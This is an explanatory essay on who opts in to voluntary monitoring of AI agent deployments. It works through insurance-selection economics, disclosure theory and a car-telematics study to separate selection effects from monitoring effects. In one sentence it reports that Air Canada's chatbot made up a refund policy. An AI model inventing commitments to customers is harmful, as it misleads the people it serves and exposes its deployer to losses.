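# Who Opts In to Voluntary Monitoring of AI Deployments

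## What does it mean for an AI deployer to opt in to monitoring?

An AI deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, opts in to monitoring when it lets an outsider check how the system behaves, although no law requires it to. The outsider may be an insurer, an auditor, a certifier, a government agency or the company that built the underlying model. Voluntary monitoring matters most for AI agents, which take an instruction in plain language, make a plan and act on it with little human oversight, for instance by placing orders or moving money.

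When monitoring is voluntary, the companies most willing to accept it may be those that already run their AI carefully. They would then have fewer accidents than the companies that refuse, even without monitoring. So a low accident rate among members is weak evidence that monitoring works. It may also mean that the scheme has missed the companies that do most of the damage.

An online shop might put an AI agent in charge of refunds. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and pays the customer or declines. It can go wrong by paying fraudsters, turning away people with a good claim, or promising something the shop never offered. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the last failure, in which Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy and the airline had to honour it.

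The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products. The developer is the company that trained the model inside the agent, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A software firm may sit between the two, selling a ready-made refund agent built on the developer's model. An insurer charges a premium and covers some of the cost when the agent makes a mistake. An auditor checks the agent, or how the shop runs it, against some standard.

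By default, insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls they describe exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers usually ask for this information in a questionnaire, which applicants often fill in wrongly, either by mistake or on purpose.

### What an outsider gets to see

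Shared logs and telemetry reveal the most. A log is a step-by-step record of what the agent did, and telemetry is usage and safety data that a running system automatically sends to an outside party. Trout and colleagues list what a developer or cloud host could pass to an insurer. For the refund shop, the insurer could learn which version of the model is running, whether the content filters are on, how often the agent issues payments, and whether large refunds actually trigger the human approval step. It could also detect the agent drifting from customer support into, say, financial advice. Most of this is a proposal, and the lead author has a stake in the market he describes because he works for a company that specialises in AI insurance. But the list is a fair guide to what the technology would allow.

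Even a complete log shows only that the agent paid a customer $80, not whether the customer deserved it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to fill this gap by mapping an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in, and the customers exposed to it onto the losses an insurance contract would cover.

An audit is a more deliberate inspection. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual classification, which is based on who carries out the audit. In a first-party audit, the shop's own staff examine the agent. In a second-party audit, someone with a contract at stake does so, such as the shop's insurer. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the agent, typically following a standard fixed in advance, though a consultant whom the shop picks and pays may also call the result a third-party audit.

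How much an auditor can conclude depends on access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale is meant for developers, but access also matters when auditing a shop that uses an AI agent. An auditor who interviews the refund manager learns less than one who tests the agent with two thousand fake complaints. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or the users change, so they want automated monitoring between in-depth inspections.

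Certification reduces an audit to a pass, so customers and insurers usually learn little more than that the deployer met a standard. The certificate's value therefore depends heavily on what the standard requires. Trout and colleagues compare four current AI standards and find that only one requires systems to reach set scores in performance tests. The other three require or recommend reliability testing without specifying what result is good enough. Two certified agents can still carry very different risks. For example, a mistake by one that trades shares will cost far more than a mistake by one that summarises documents.

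With incident reporting, the deployer tells an outsider what went wrong, ideally including near misses. The usual model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and Trout and colleagues want a voluntary, anonymised equivalent for AI at NIST, the US standards agency. The outsider sees only the failures that the deployer noticed and chose to report. If one deployer files twelve reports and another files none, the first might be careless, but it might equally be the only one checking.

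Government testing is the least relevant to the refund shop. Governments test the most capable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores with insurers. Those scores would describe the developer's model but not whether this shop lets the agent pay out $5,000 without anyone's approval.

A deployer can accept one monitoring scheme and refuse another, so whether it counts as opting in depends on the scheme. It may join to get a discount on its insurance premium or to reassure wary business clients. The Institute for Law & AI sees certificates and proofs of insurance as a way for young AI vendors to signal that they are trustworthy.

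### Careful and careless shops choosing differently

Suppose two shops use the same AI agent to issue refunds. One caps payments at $100 and sends anything unusual to a person, while the other lets the agent pay any amount. The shops look alike from outside. An insurer offers them an ordinary policy at a flat price and a cheaper one for shops that share their logs. The price of the second policy rises later if the logs look bad.

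A careful deployer expects its logs to earn it the discount and chooses the monitored policy, while a careless one expects its logs to cost it money and buys the ordinary policy. The monitored policy therefore has advantageous selection, which means that lower-risk parties choose a scheme or contract more often than higher-risk ones do. The ordinary policy has adverse selection, which is the reverse. It makes little sense to ask whether "the AI insurance market" has adverse or advantageous selection without specifying the contract.

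The older theory predicted only adverse selection. Einav and Finkelstein (2011) explain in *Selection in Insurance Markets* that if buyers differ only in how likely they are to suffer a loss, the ones who will pay most for insurance are the ones who cost most to insure. If buyers also differ in how cautious they are, the pattern can reverse, because a cautious person may both buy insurance and take care. De Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, modelled this with risk-tolerant people who take few precautions and are also disinclined to insure. Marginal Revolution's *Advantageous Selection* (2026) points out that people who buy a lot of life insurance tend to eat well and see their doctor, and that insurers therefore charge less per unit for larger policies.

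Moral hazard arises after the choice, when someone takes less care because someone else bears the cost or because nobody can observe the care. Once an insurer pays for wrongful refunds, the shop has less reason to employ someone to review refunds. Monitoring gives the shop a reason to keep the reviewer, because the insurer can raise the price if it sees that the reviewer has gone.

In practice the two problems occur together. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) covers the case where insurance appeals more to people who find taking care expensive, as long as the insurer cannot observe how much care they take. A shop might pick the unmonitored policy because it plans to let the reviewer go.

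### Splitting the gap

Two definitions are needed. The selection effect is the part of the difference between joiners and non-joiners that would exist without any monitoring. The monitoring effect is the change in conduct or harm that monitoring itself causes. Together they make up the difference an observer would see:

observed gap = (non-joiners' risk − joiners' risk if unmonitored) + (joiners' risk if unmonitored − joiners' risk when monitored)

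The first bracket is the selection effect and the second is the monitoring effect. To put numbers on it, all of them invented, say that shops outside the scheme have 10 refund incidents per million tasks, and shops inside it have 5. Say also that the shops inside would have had 7 if they had never joined. Then:

10 − 5 = (10 − 7) + (7 − 5) = 3 + 2

The gap is 5, of which selection accounts for 3 and monitoring for 2. Someone advertising the scheme could truthfully say that members have half as many incidents as other shops, but the scheme itself would have cut members' incidents by only 2 in 7, or about 29%.

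The 7 has to be estimated, because nobody can count the incidents that would have happened if the deployers who opted in had stayed out. Quite different explanations fit the same observed gap.

| Invented case (incidents per million tasks) | Non-joiners | Joiners if unmonitored | Joiners when monitored | Observed gap | Selection effect | Monitoring effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund shops above | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
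| Careful shops join and change nothing | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average shops join and improve | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Risky shops join and improve | 10 | 13 | 10 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

In the last row, which people tend to forget, members look no better than anyone else, yet monitoring has prevented more incidents per million tasks than in the first row. Einav and Finkelstein describe the same kind of cancelling in ordinary insurance, where insured and uninsured people may cost the same because advantageous selection and moral hazard offset each other.

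This problem is not specific to AI. The *Handbook on Impact Evaluation*, a World Bank textbook, gives the general formula: the raw difference between participants and non-participants equals the programme's effect on participants plus a bias term, E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0], where Y(0) is the outcome without the programme and T = 1 marks those who took part. The bias is the average difference there would have been between the two groups without the programme. The raw comparison gives the right answer only if this bias is zero. (The handbook subtracts non-participants from participants, so the shop figures come out negative: −5 = −2 − 3.)

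Self-selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. A textbook chapter, *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, imagines aliens observing hospitals during the COVID pandemic. They see that patients on ventilators die more often than other patients, conclude that the machines are killing people, and remove them. More patients then die, because doctors had put the sickest people on ventilators. For voluntary programmes, the usual error seems to be overstating the benefits. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* links this tendency to self-selection and poor data. With good records, though, researchers can estimate how much of a difference comes from who joins and how much from the programme itself. Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, did this for drivers who let a US car insurer track them, and found that both contributed.

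The monitoring effect of 2 applies to the shops that joined. Forcing the others to join might have a larger effect, since they have more room to improve, or a smaller one, if they treat monitoring as paperwork. The figure of 10 is also hard to measure, because it has to come from shops that declined to share data. If those shops notice only half their incidents, the recorded figure is 5, and the gap disappears from the statistics even though nothing about the shops has changed.

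### Why it matters who joins

A scheme's direct effect on total harm is the share of harm that joiners would cause without monitoring, multiplied by the fraction of that harm that monitoring removes. Suppose joiners cause 8% of all harm from refund agents and monitoring cuts their harm by 30%. Then total harm falls by 8% × 30% = 2.4%.

That number is small for a scheme whose members have half the incident rate of everyone else. The 8% is a share of harm, not of shops or refunds. At the rates used earlier, joiners would have to handle about 11% of all tasks to account for 8% of the incidents, because they were safer to begin with. A scheme that attracts careful deployers more strongly has less harm to prevent among its members.

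Better monitoring helps only so much. If it removed 60% of joiners' harm instead of 30%, the total would fall by 4.8%, and even perfect monitoring could not get past 8%. Keeping the 30% cut but recruiting deployers that cause 40% of the harm would bring the total down by 12%. (These figures are illustrations too.)

The 2.4% leaves out any effect on shops outside the scheme. Customers might move to certified shops, which would reduce harm somewhat even if the monitoring had no effect. Lessons can also spread. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, in which US anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential malpractice claims to work out safer practices. In the 1970s anaesthesia killed roughly one patient in 10,000, and two decades later the rate was a tenth of that. The project gets much of the credit, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much it deserves.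 If a refund scheme published the failures its members had found, a shop that never joined could still fix the same fault.

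## Who would theory expect to volunteer?

When the most careful deployers accept monitoring to earn a discount, the deployers that refuse become a riskier group on average, and an insurer will charge them more. The higher price gives the next most careful deployers a reason to accept monitoring too. Economists call this unravelling. Each safer group reveals itself by accepting, until refusal marks a deployer as high-risk. If this ran to the end, nearly every deployer would volunteer, including careless ones, and the scheme would work much like a mandatory one.

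In practice, sellers often don't disclose the quality of what they sell. In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list why unravelling fails as the first of three theoretical issues. The reason matters for AI monitoring because different reasons keep different deployers from opting in.

### Why silence looks bad

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may leave the label blank or write something vague, but may not lie. Buyers who read "at least six apples" should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and got a better price. By the same reasoning, they should assume a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best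 to write the true number, even if the seller is a monopolist the buyers have never dealt with.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The salesman can always tell the whole truth, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the truth would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. If the buyer understands the salesman's motives, that opinion is also right on average, so it cannot be too high either, and the buyer ends up knowing everything that matters.

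Both proofs assume that disclosure is free and truthful, and that outsiders know what the seller is withholding. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that antifraud rules must be strong enough to stop sellers from lying. Someone must also be able to check the claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor. The number of refunds an AI agent issued is like the diamond's weight, while "our agent treats customers fairly" is closer to the doctor's claim.

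The assumption about withheld information is harder to meet. Milgrom concedes that it takes an extreme form in his model, where the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An insurer could be suspicious of a refund shop for not sharing a record of every time an employee overrides the agent only if it knew the shop kept one. Grossman, discussing house sales, says that a disclosure law may help when buyers have no idea what to ask. Insurers that have never covered an AI agent may be in that position.

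The outsider also has to act on what it learns. Milgrom's model has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing useful. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside because a buyer has no good reason to ignore precise information. An insurer might have a reason, though, if it has no claims history to show which patterns in a log lead to losses.

### Three deployers and one premium

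Suppose there are three equally common types of deployer, with expected yearly losses of $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000. All the dollar figures for deployers in this example and its variations are invented. Insurers cannot tell the types apart, make no profit, and charge everyone the average, $60,000. Every deployer buys cover. Monitoring reveals a deployer's expected loss, which then becomes its premium, but for now it does not change anyone's behavior.

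If monitoring is free, the safest deployers join at once and pay $20,000 instead of $60,000. The remaining deployers have an average loss of $80,000, so the unmonitored premium rises to that amount. The middle deployers then join too, because doing so saves them $20,000. Only the riskiest remain, and their premium rises to $100,000. They pay the same whether or not they join, because an insurer can now infer their risk as accurately from a refusal as from logs.

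If monitoring costs each deployer $30,000, the safest pay $50,000 in total to join, including their $20,000 premium. That is less than the $60,000 premium they would pay unmonitored, so they join, and the unmonitored premium rises to $80,000. The middle deployers would pay $90,000 in total to join, so they stay out and the unravelling stops. If monitoring costs $45,000, even the safest would pay $65,000 to join, so nobody does and the premium stays at $60,000.

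| Cost of monitoring | Safest pay in total | Middle pay in total | Riskiest pay in total | Premium without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 (join) | $60,000 (join) | $100,000 (either way) | $100,000 |
| $30,000 | $50,000 (join) | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| $45,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Participation is very sensitive to cost here. An extra $15,000 takes it from a third of deployers to none.

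The outcome also depends on where the market starts, since these results assume that no one has joined yet. If all the safest deployers had already joined at a cost of $45,000, the unmonitored premium would be $80,000, and each of them would rather pay $65,000 to stay than leave. They would stay even though the old pool cost them only $60,000. An insurer might try to force this outcome by charging unmonitored customers $80,000 from the first day, but a rival could win everyone back by offering the old $60,000 policy. Jin and Vasserman found that competition did stop a US car insurer from using surcharges to force drivers into monitoring.

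In the $30,000 case, the safest deployers save $10,000 each, while the others pay $20,000 more each. With one deployer of each type, the total bill rises from $180,000 to $210,000. The extra $30,000 is exactly the cost of the monitoring, which has prevented no refund errors. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded more generally that when disclosure is costly, a free market can produce too much of it. He even suggested subsidising sales without disclosure, though he cautioned that the result seemed to depend on his assumption that nobody can misrepresent the facts. In the example, monitoring is worth paying for only if it does more than sort deployers, either by changing their conduct or by moving business towards the safer ones.

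### What keeps deployers out

The $30,000 can include anything a deployer dislikes about being watched, whether or not an auditor charges a fee. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver in their study would pay $93 to avoid being tracked, and this reluctance helps keep the unmonitored pool from unravelling.

Privacy and trade secrets can keep safe deployers out of monitoring. A hospital's agent handles patient records, and a trading firm's prompts may reveal its strategy. Suppose that monitoring is free for most deployers but that half of the safest type cannot share logs. The other safe deployers join, then the middle ones, and the unmonitored premium settles at about $73,000. The riskiest now pay $73,000 instead of $100,000 because some of the unmonitored deployers are safe. Those safe deployers pay $73,000 to insure a $20,000 risk, so they might well drop their cover, which would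 raise the premium to $100,000.

Stored logs also create legal risk, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refused could demand them in a lawsuit. Grossman describes a similar problem in securities law, where investors who lose money can sue over undisclosed facts and search the seller's records. Sellers respond by disclosing so much that the disclosures no longer reveal quality. A careless shop has more damaging entries in its logs, so legal risk should usually deter it more than a careful one. A large, careful company may still worry more than a small, careless one, since it has more money to lose.

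Many deployers do not know their own risk. As *Certification Design with Common Values* explains, Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure stays partial when some sellers are uninformed, because sellers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose half of deployers have never tested their agents, so they have nothing to show an insurer, and the informed half contains the three types in equal numbers. The safest and middle types disclose. The riskiest stay silent along with the untested deployers, whose average loss is $60,000. The premium for this silent group is $70,000, so the riskiest informed deployers pay $30,000 less than if they had disclosed.

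But opting in to monitoring differs from handing over an existing test result. An untested deployer can agree to share logs from now on and let the insurer work out its risk. Its premium would then average $60,000, which is less than $70,000, but it might still refuse because the premium could turn out to be $100,000. If it would pay more than $10,000 to avoid that gamble, it stays out. Free private testing before the decision would remove the gamble for deployers that turn out to be safe, and would leave the others pooled with fewer safe deployers.

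Selection is stronger when monitoring costs careful deployers less. A deployer that already keeps clean logs and has a compliance team can open its records cheaply, while a disorganised one would have to put these in place first. If the average cost stays at $45,000 but the safest pay $15,000, the middle $45,000 and the riskiest $75,000, the safest join, because joining costs them $35,000 in total and staying out costs $60,000. Nobody joined when everyone faced the same $45,000. Jin and Vasserman see this pattern among drivers, in that safer drivers mind tracking less.

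Some obstacles to voluntary monitoring have little to do with the deployer's costs. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An insurer that lets a customer choose which ten measures to report should expect the best ten. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, study products with several qualities that customers value differently. With some mixes of customers, both good and bad firms may stay silent even when disclosure is free. Insurers may also have reasons not to adopt monitoring. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market*, model two car insurers and show that if one adopts monitoring, the other may decline it even when it is free, because the two can then pursue different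 drivers and compete less on price. Careless deployers might therefore always find an insurer willing to cover them without monitoring.

A seller that cannot cheaply prove its quality may be able to offer a warranty instead. Grossman shows that a seller who offers less than full coverage against breakdown will look like a low-quality one, even if nobody can inspect the product. A software firm could promise to repay every wrongful refund its agent issues. This could reassure shops without the firm having to share its logs. But Grossman's basic model assumes the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, and a shop that can remove the agent's payment cap can affect it a great deal.

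### Cautious companies

While the unravelling argument starts from the price of risk, another starts from temperament and holds that cautious people both buy insurance and take care. *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (Hemenway, 1992) supported this idea with survey evidence that people with motor liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive, and more likely to look after their health.

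de Meza and Webb start from the same difference in attitudes to risk but add what happens to prices. Cautious customers keep the premium low, and the low premium draws in some reckless people who would not otherwise have bothered with insurance. A tax on insurance would drive the reckless out again, and in their model it can make some people better off without making anyone worse off. (The result depends on insurers having administrative costs.) An AI scheme with generous rewards could have the same trouble. Its careful founding members make the badge or discount valuable, and the value attracts deployers who care about little else.

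Recent evidence shows that advantageous selection happens. Afoakwah, Byrnes and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for selection bias and moral hazard in private health insurance*, studied patients in Australian hospitals with heart and circulatory disease. Those with private insurance had fewer other illnesses and made less use of services it did not cover, such as emergency departments. Australian insurers do not set premiums by individual risk, so one might expect the sickest people to buy the most cover.

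Caution may not always have this effect. *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets* notes that when people differ in both risk and risk tolerance, those with more insurance may be safer or riskier than the rest. In *Adverse selection, moral hazard and propitious selection*, De Donder and Hindriks (2008) assume that cautious people take more care under any given policy and will pay more for cover, but show that cautious buyers can still end up riskier. To separate cautious customers from the rest, insurers have to sell them more cover than they want, and people with a lot of cover take less care. This objection is much weaker for a monitored policy, because it assumes the insurer cannot see how much care the customer takes.

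A bigger problem is that these arguments are about buying insurance, which is a different decision from accepting monitoring. A cautious company wants insurance because it dislikes surprises, but a premium that depends on its logs can change unexpectedly. Caution should make the company more willing to join if it already knows its logs are clean, but may keep it out if it has never checked them. So the temperament argument applies best to companies that have already tested their agents.

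### Careless companies joining for cover

If a badge pays every member equally and nobody checks their conduct, careful deployers no longer earn more from joining than careless ones. If the badge is also free, all three types of deployer join. The average member then has the same expected loss as the average deployer, $60,000, so customers learn nothing from seeing the badge.

With a fee, the result can be worse. Say the badge brings any member $10,000 of extra business and also helps members avoid awkward questions from regulators and journalists. The safest deployers don't need this protection, but it is worth $5,000 to the middle ones and $20,000 to the riskiest. At a fee of $12,000, the safest stay out and the other two groups join, so members have an average expected loss of $80,000 and non-members only $20,000. If customers notice and the extra business disappears, the middle deployers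 leave too, while the riskiest stay as long as the badge still protects them.

A written code of conduct does not solve this by itself. Conscientious members spend money on following it, so membership costs least for careless companies that sign and change nothing. Economists have tested this idea on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme.

*Coarse Grades* argues that a certifier can attract more participants by publishing only a pass or fail instead of exact scores, and that the information gained from the extra participants can outweigh the detail lost. In the earlier example, where monitoring costs each deployer $45,000, the middle type would pay $105,000 in total to join under exact scores, which is more than the highest premium it could face outside. If a pass mark admits the safest and middle types together, each pays a premium of $40,000, or $85,000 including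 monitoring. Both would accept that if the premium outside had risen to $100,000. The safest deployers would still prefer exact scores, because under the pass mark they subsidise the middle ones.

### Companies that can improve cheaply

So far the joiners have differed in how risky they are. They may also differ in how much monitoring would change them, and they probably have some idea of this when they choose. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, in *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, examined the same issue in health plans. They distinguish the level of a person's medical spending, meaning what the person would spend without insurance, from the slope, meaning how much more the person spends when insurance pays. In the simplest form of their model, someone who pays a share *c* of each bill spends

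λ + ω(1 − c)

where λ is the level and ω is the slope. With no insurance, *c* is 1 and spending is λ. With full insurance, *c* is 0 and spending is λ + ω. Someone with a large ω gets more out of a generous plan and so has an extra reason to choose it.

Einav and colleagues fitted a fuller version to the choices of US employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer. The slope mattered about as much as expected health when employees chose between a plan with no deductible and one with a high deductible, where they would pay the first few thousand dollars themselves. People who would have cut their spending a lot under the high deductible tended to avoid it. An employer that offered such a plan as an option would therefore save less than the average employee's response would suggest.

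A monitored policy resembles a high-deductible health plan because the buyer bears more of the cost of its own carelessness. By analogy, it would attract shops that have little to change, so monitoring would have little effect. But Einav and colleagues stress that theory alone cannot settle the direction of selection, and the reward for joining may well reverse it. At Alcoa, employees with the same family coverage saved the same premium by choosing the high deductible, however much they then cut their spending. If a shop's premium instead falls as its own losses fall, a shop that can improve cheaply has more to gain from joining.

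The example of the three deployers and a $30,000 monitoring cost changes if the riskiest deployer has an inexpensive fix. Suppose its agent can issue refunds of any size, and a payment cap costing $5,000 would reduce its expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. Under the flat premium, it doesn't add the cap because the insurer would keep the savings. With monitoring, it pays a $20,000 premium, $5,000 for the cap and $30,000 for being monitored. The total is $55,000, less than the $60,000 flat premium, so it joins. The safest deployer also joins, for $50,000, while the middle one, which has no inexpensive fix, stays out.

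Before joining, the two members had an average expected loss of $60,000, the same as the shop that stayed out. After joining, their average was $20,000, so the selection effect is zero and the monitoring effect is $40,000 per member. Someone who assumed that volunteers were already more careful would have wrongly attributed the whole improvement to selection.

The Alcoa study also gives a rough comparison between the value of sorting people by risk and the value of changing their behavior. In its simulations, an insurer that could price every employee's plan on true risk would raise welfare by about $52 per employee. One that could identify the spending caused by insurance, and refuse to pay for it, would raise it by about $490. These figures are specific to Alcoa's workforce and plans, and no AI insurer can monitor that perfectly. But they suggest that a scheme with riskier members who improve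 could be worth more than one with safer members who don't.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what they predict about members, non-members and participation.

| Explanation | Joiners | Non-joiners | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, truthful monitoring | Everyone except perhaps the riskiest | The riskiest, if anyone | Nearly complete |
| Costly monitoring | The safest | Middle and high risk | Partial, and zero above some cost |
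| Secrecy or ignorance of one's own risk | Safer deployers that know their risk and can share logs | The riskiest, mixed with secretive or untested ones | Partial even when monitoring is free |
| General caution | Careful deployers, especially those with tested agents | Risk-tolerant ones | Depends on how common caution is |
| Unchecked badge with equal rewards | Anyone if it is free, riskier deployers if there is a fee | Careful ones that gain little | High when it is free |
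| Expected improvement | Deployers that can cut losses cheaply, if rewards follow results | Those for whom care is expensive | Rises with the reward for improving |

A high participation rate is consistent with both the best scheme in the table and the worst, because nearly everyone joins whether the scheme offers free, accurate monitoring or a free, meaningless badge. Insurance premiums help to distinguish the two. When monitoring is accurate, insurers charge members very different premiums and charge high premiums to those that refuse, whereas a meaningless badge gives insurers no reason to charge members and non-members differently.

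When only some deployers join, their earlier records are more useful. If monitoring is costly and does not change conduct, members should have had fewer losses than other deployers before they joined. If they joined because they could improve cheaply, their earlier records may be ordinary or bad, but their losses should fall once monitoring begins.

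## Which drivers let their car insurer track them?

Jin and Vasserman found that drivers who volunteered to be tracked by a US car insurer were safer than its other customers even without tracking, and drove more safely still while they were tracked. This change in driving explained more of the gap between the two groups than the difference in who joined. Jin and Vasserman could not see claims from before drivers became customers, so they used what happened after the tracking stopped to judge how safely the volunteers drove without it.

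The data cover more than one million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The average driver was 33 and filed 0.05 liability claims per six months, or one every ten years. A liability claim follows an accident that involves someone else and is at least partly the driver's fault. Drivers cannot easily hide such accidents, so tracked drivers are unlikely to look safer just because they reported fewer of them.

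The insurer invited new customers to plug a small device into their car for up to six months. Devices and phone apps that record how someone drives are called telematics. This one recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and it could beep when the driver did something that would count against them. Volunteers got a small discount immediately, then a further discount or a surcharge at renewal, depending on how the insurer scored their driving. The average tracked driver saved about 7% at renewal. Customers knew what the device measured but not how the insurer used the measurements to set a price. Those who refused paid the same base price as those who joined.

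### What happened when the device came off

A volunteer's claims might change between one period and the next for reasons that have nothing to do with tracking, such as the weather. The difference-in-differences method removes such trends by subtracting the change among drivers who never had a device. For each driver and each six-month period, Jin and Vasserman estimate

claims = α + τ·joined + ω·after + θ·(joined × after) + controls

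where *joined* is 1 for drivers who finished the programme and *after* is 1 once tracking has ended. The number of interest is θ, the extra change among joiners when the device comes off. Without the controls, the estimates imply these claim rates:

| Liability claims per 1,000 drivers per six months | First six months | Following year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners (tracked in the first six months) | 32 | 39 | +7 |
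| Other drivers (never tracked) | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| Joiners minus others | −13 | −5 | +8 |

Drivers who opted in to tracking filed more claims after it ended, while other drivers filed about as many as before. The estimated difference between these changes, θ, is 8 claims per 1,000 drivers. Controlling for factors including the driver's age, car, location, credit record and past accidents raises it to 9, or 23% of the claims that the drivers who opted in would have filed without tracking.

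That 23% understates the effect of a full six months of monitoring, because the typical participant had the device for only 142 of about 182 days. Scaling up to the full period gives 23% × 182/142, or about 29.5%, which is the source of the 30% that people usually quote from the study.

The method assumes that, without tracking, joiners' claims would have followed the same trend as everyone else's. Jin and Vasserman could not check this on earlier years, so they used later ones and found that claims in the two groups moved in parallel once all the devices were off.

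### How much was selection

In a separate comparison of the first six months, again with controls, joiners had 0.014 fewer claims each than other drivers. Split as in the refund-shop example, with selection first and monitoring second, the gap is:

0.014 = 0.005 + 0.009

Monitoring therefore accounts for 64% of the gap and selection for the other 36%. These shares are rough estimates. The 0.014 and the 0.009 each have a standard error of about 0.001. Also, the regression that produced the 0.009 includes only drivers who stayed with the insurer for 18 months, and among them the initial gap is 0.012. Using 0.012 instead of 0.014 would raise monitoring's share to 75%.

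The 0.005 is a gap between drivers who looked alike in the insurer's data. If the programme had attracted mostly middle-aged drivers with clean records, the controls would have removed that difference. Among AI deployers, a similar gap would exist if two shops of the same size used the same refund agent and the one that volunteered for monitoring had fewer incidents, for reasons that don't appear on its application form.

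Joining was still a weak sign of safety for any one driver. Jin and Vasserman sorted those who finished the programme into five groups by score and looked at their claims over the next six months. The best group was 60% safer than the drivers who had stayed out, but the worst was 40% riskier. An insurer that knew only who had joined would have missed most of these differences, and so would a customer who saw a membership badge but not the score.

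If the device taught drivers lasting good habits, their claims would stay low after it was removed, and the method would wrongly count that improvement as selection. Jin and Vasserman looked for such learning using drivers' earlier speeding records and found no clear sign of it. Trials that assign tracking at random can test for it more directly.

The 30% also applies only to people who chose to join. Jin and Vasserman suspect that drivers who refused are less able to change how they drive. If so, making everyone accept a device would cut claims by less than 30%. Their sample is also limited to one insurer, which offered tracking only to new customers, and to policies with a single driver and a single car. The same person therefore heard the beep, could brake more gently and would get the discount, whereas in a company that runs an AI agent, these roles may fall to three different people.

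### Drivers who quit after seeing their discount

Drivers who opted in could still unplug the device without penalty for roughly the first two months, and during that time the insurer told them what discount they were on track to get. Anyone who quit later got the largest possible surcharge. Of the drivers who started, 27% did not finish, and 97% of those who quit did so during the penalty-free period.

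These dropouts had claims only 4% lower than people who had never joined. Drivers who finished had claims 22% lower than the unmonitored group in the six months after tracking. If the two figures are comparable, claims for everyone who started were about 17% lower (0.73 × 22% + 0.27 × 4%). Roughly a fifth of the finishers' advantage would then come from safer drivers being more likely to finish, and the rest from their being more likely to sign up.

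Drivers did not quit the programme because of accidents. Of more than 10,000 claims by drivers who had started it, only 13 fell within a week of the driver quitting. A disappointing forecast is a likelier reason, although some drivers may have left because the device annoyed them or because they realised they could not drive any better. Losing this last group would inflate the 30% estimate, because the drivers who stayed would be those who respond best to monitoring. Jin and Vasserman therefore repeated the analysis on everyone who had started, and found a larger monitoring effect after adjusting for the time each driver spent with the device.

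The main analysis treats dropouts as if they had never joined, which suits a study of who ends up in the programme. Someone evaluating an AI scheme with a free trial would need to know about the deployers that left during the trial, because a list of members at the end of the year would show only those that liked what the insurer told them.

### What drivers would pay to avoid tracking

Between 10% and 20% of the insurer's new customers typically finished the programme, depending on the state and the year. Many others could have saved money by joining. The average driver would pay $93, or about 12% of a year's premium, to avoid tracking, according to an estimate of what held these customers back.

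Jin and Vasserman inferred this figure from drivers' choices rather than asking them for it. They first estimated how much money joining was worth to each driver, given the discounts on offer, the driver's risk and the chance of a bad score. They then worked out how much drivers must have disliked tracking for so few of them to accept. Changes in the sign-up discount over time helped with the estimate because they showed how many more people joined when the discount was larger. The estimate is between $80 and $105 for half of drivers.

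The $93 is a leftover, so it includes everything that kept people away, including privacy, the effort of driving carefully, the bother of making another decision and mistaken ideas about the programme. The model also assumes that drivers know how risky they are, which is doubtful. *Most US drivers think they're safer than average, survey finds* (Recamara, 2026) reports on research by Arity, a telematics company, in which 82% of drivers admitted to risky habits. People who overrate their driving probably expect a larger discount than they will get. Those who still refuse must dislike tracking even more than the model estimates, while those who accept are the kind of people who would quit after seeing the forecast.

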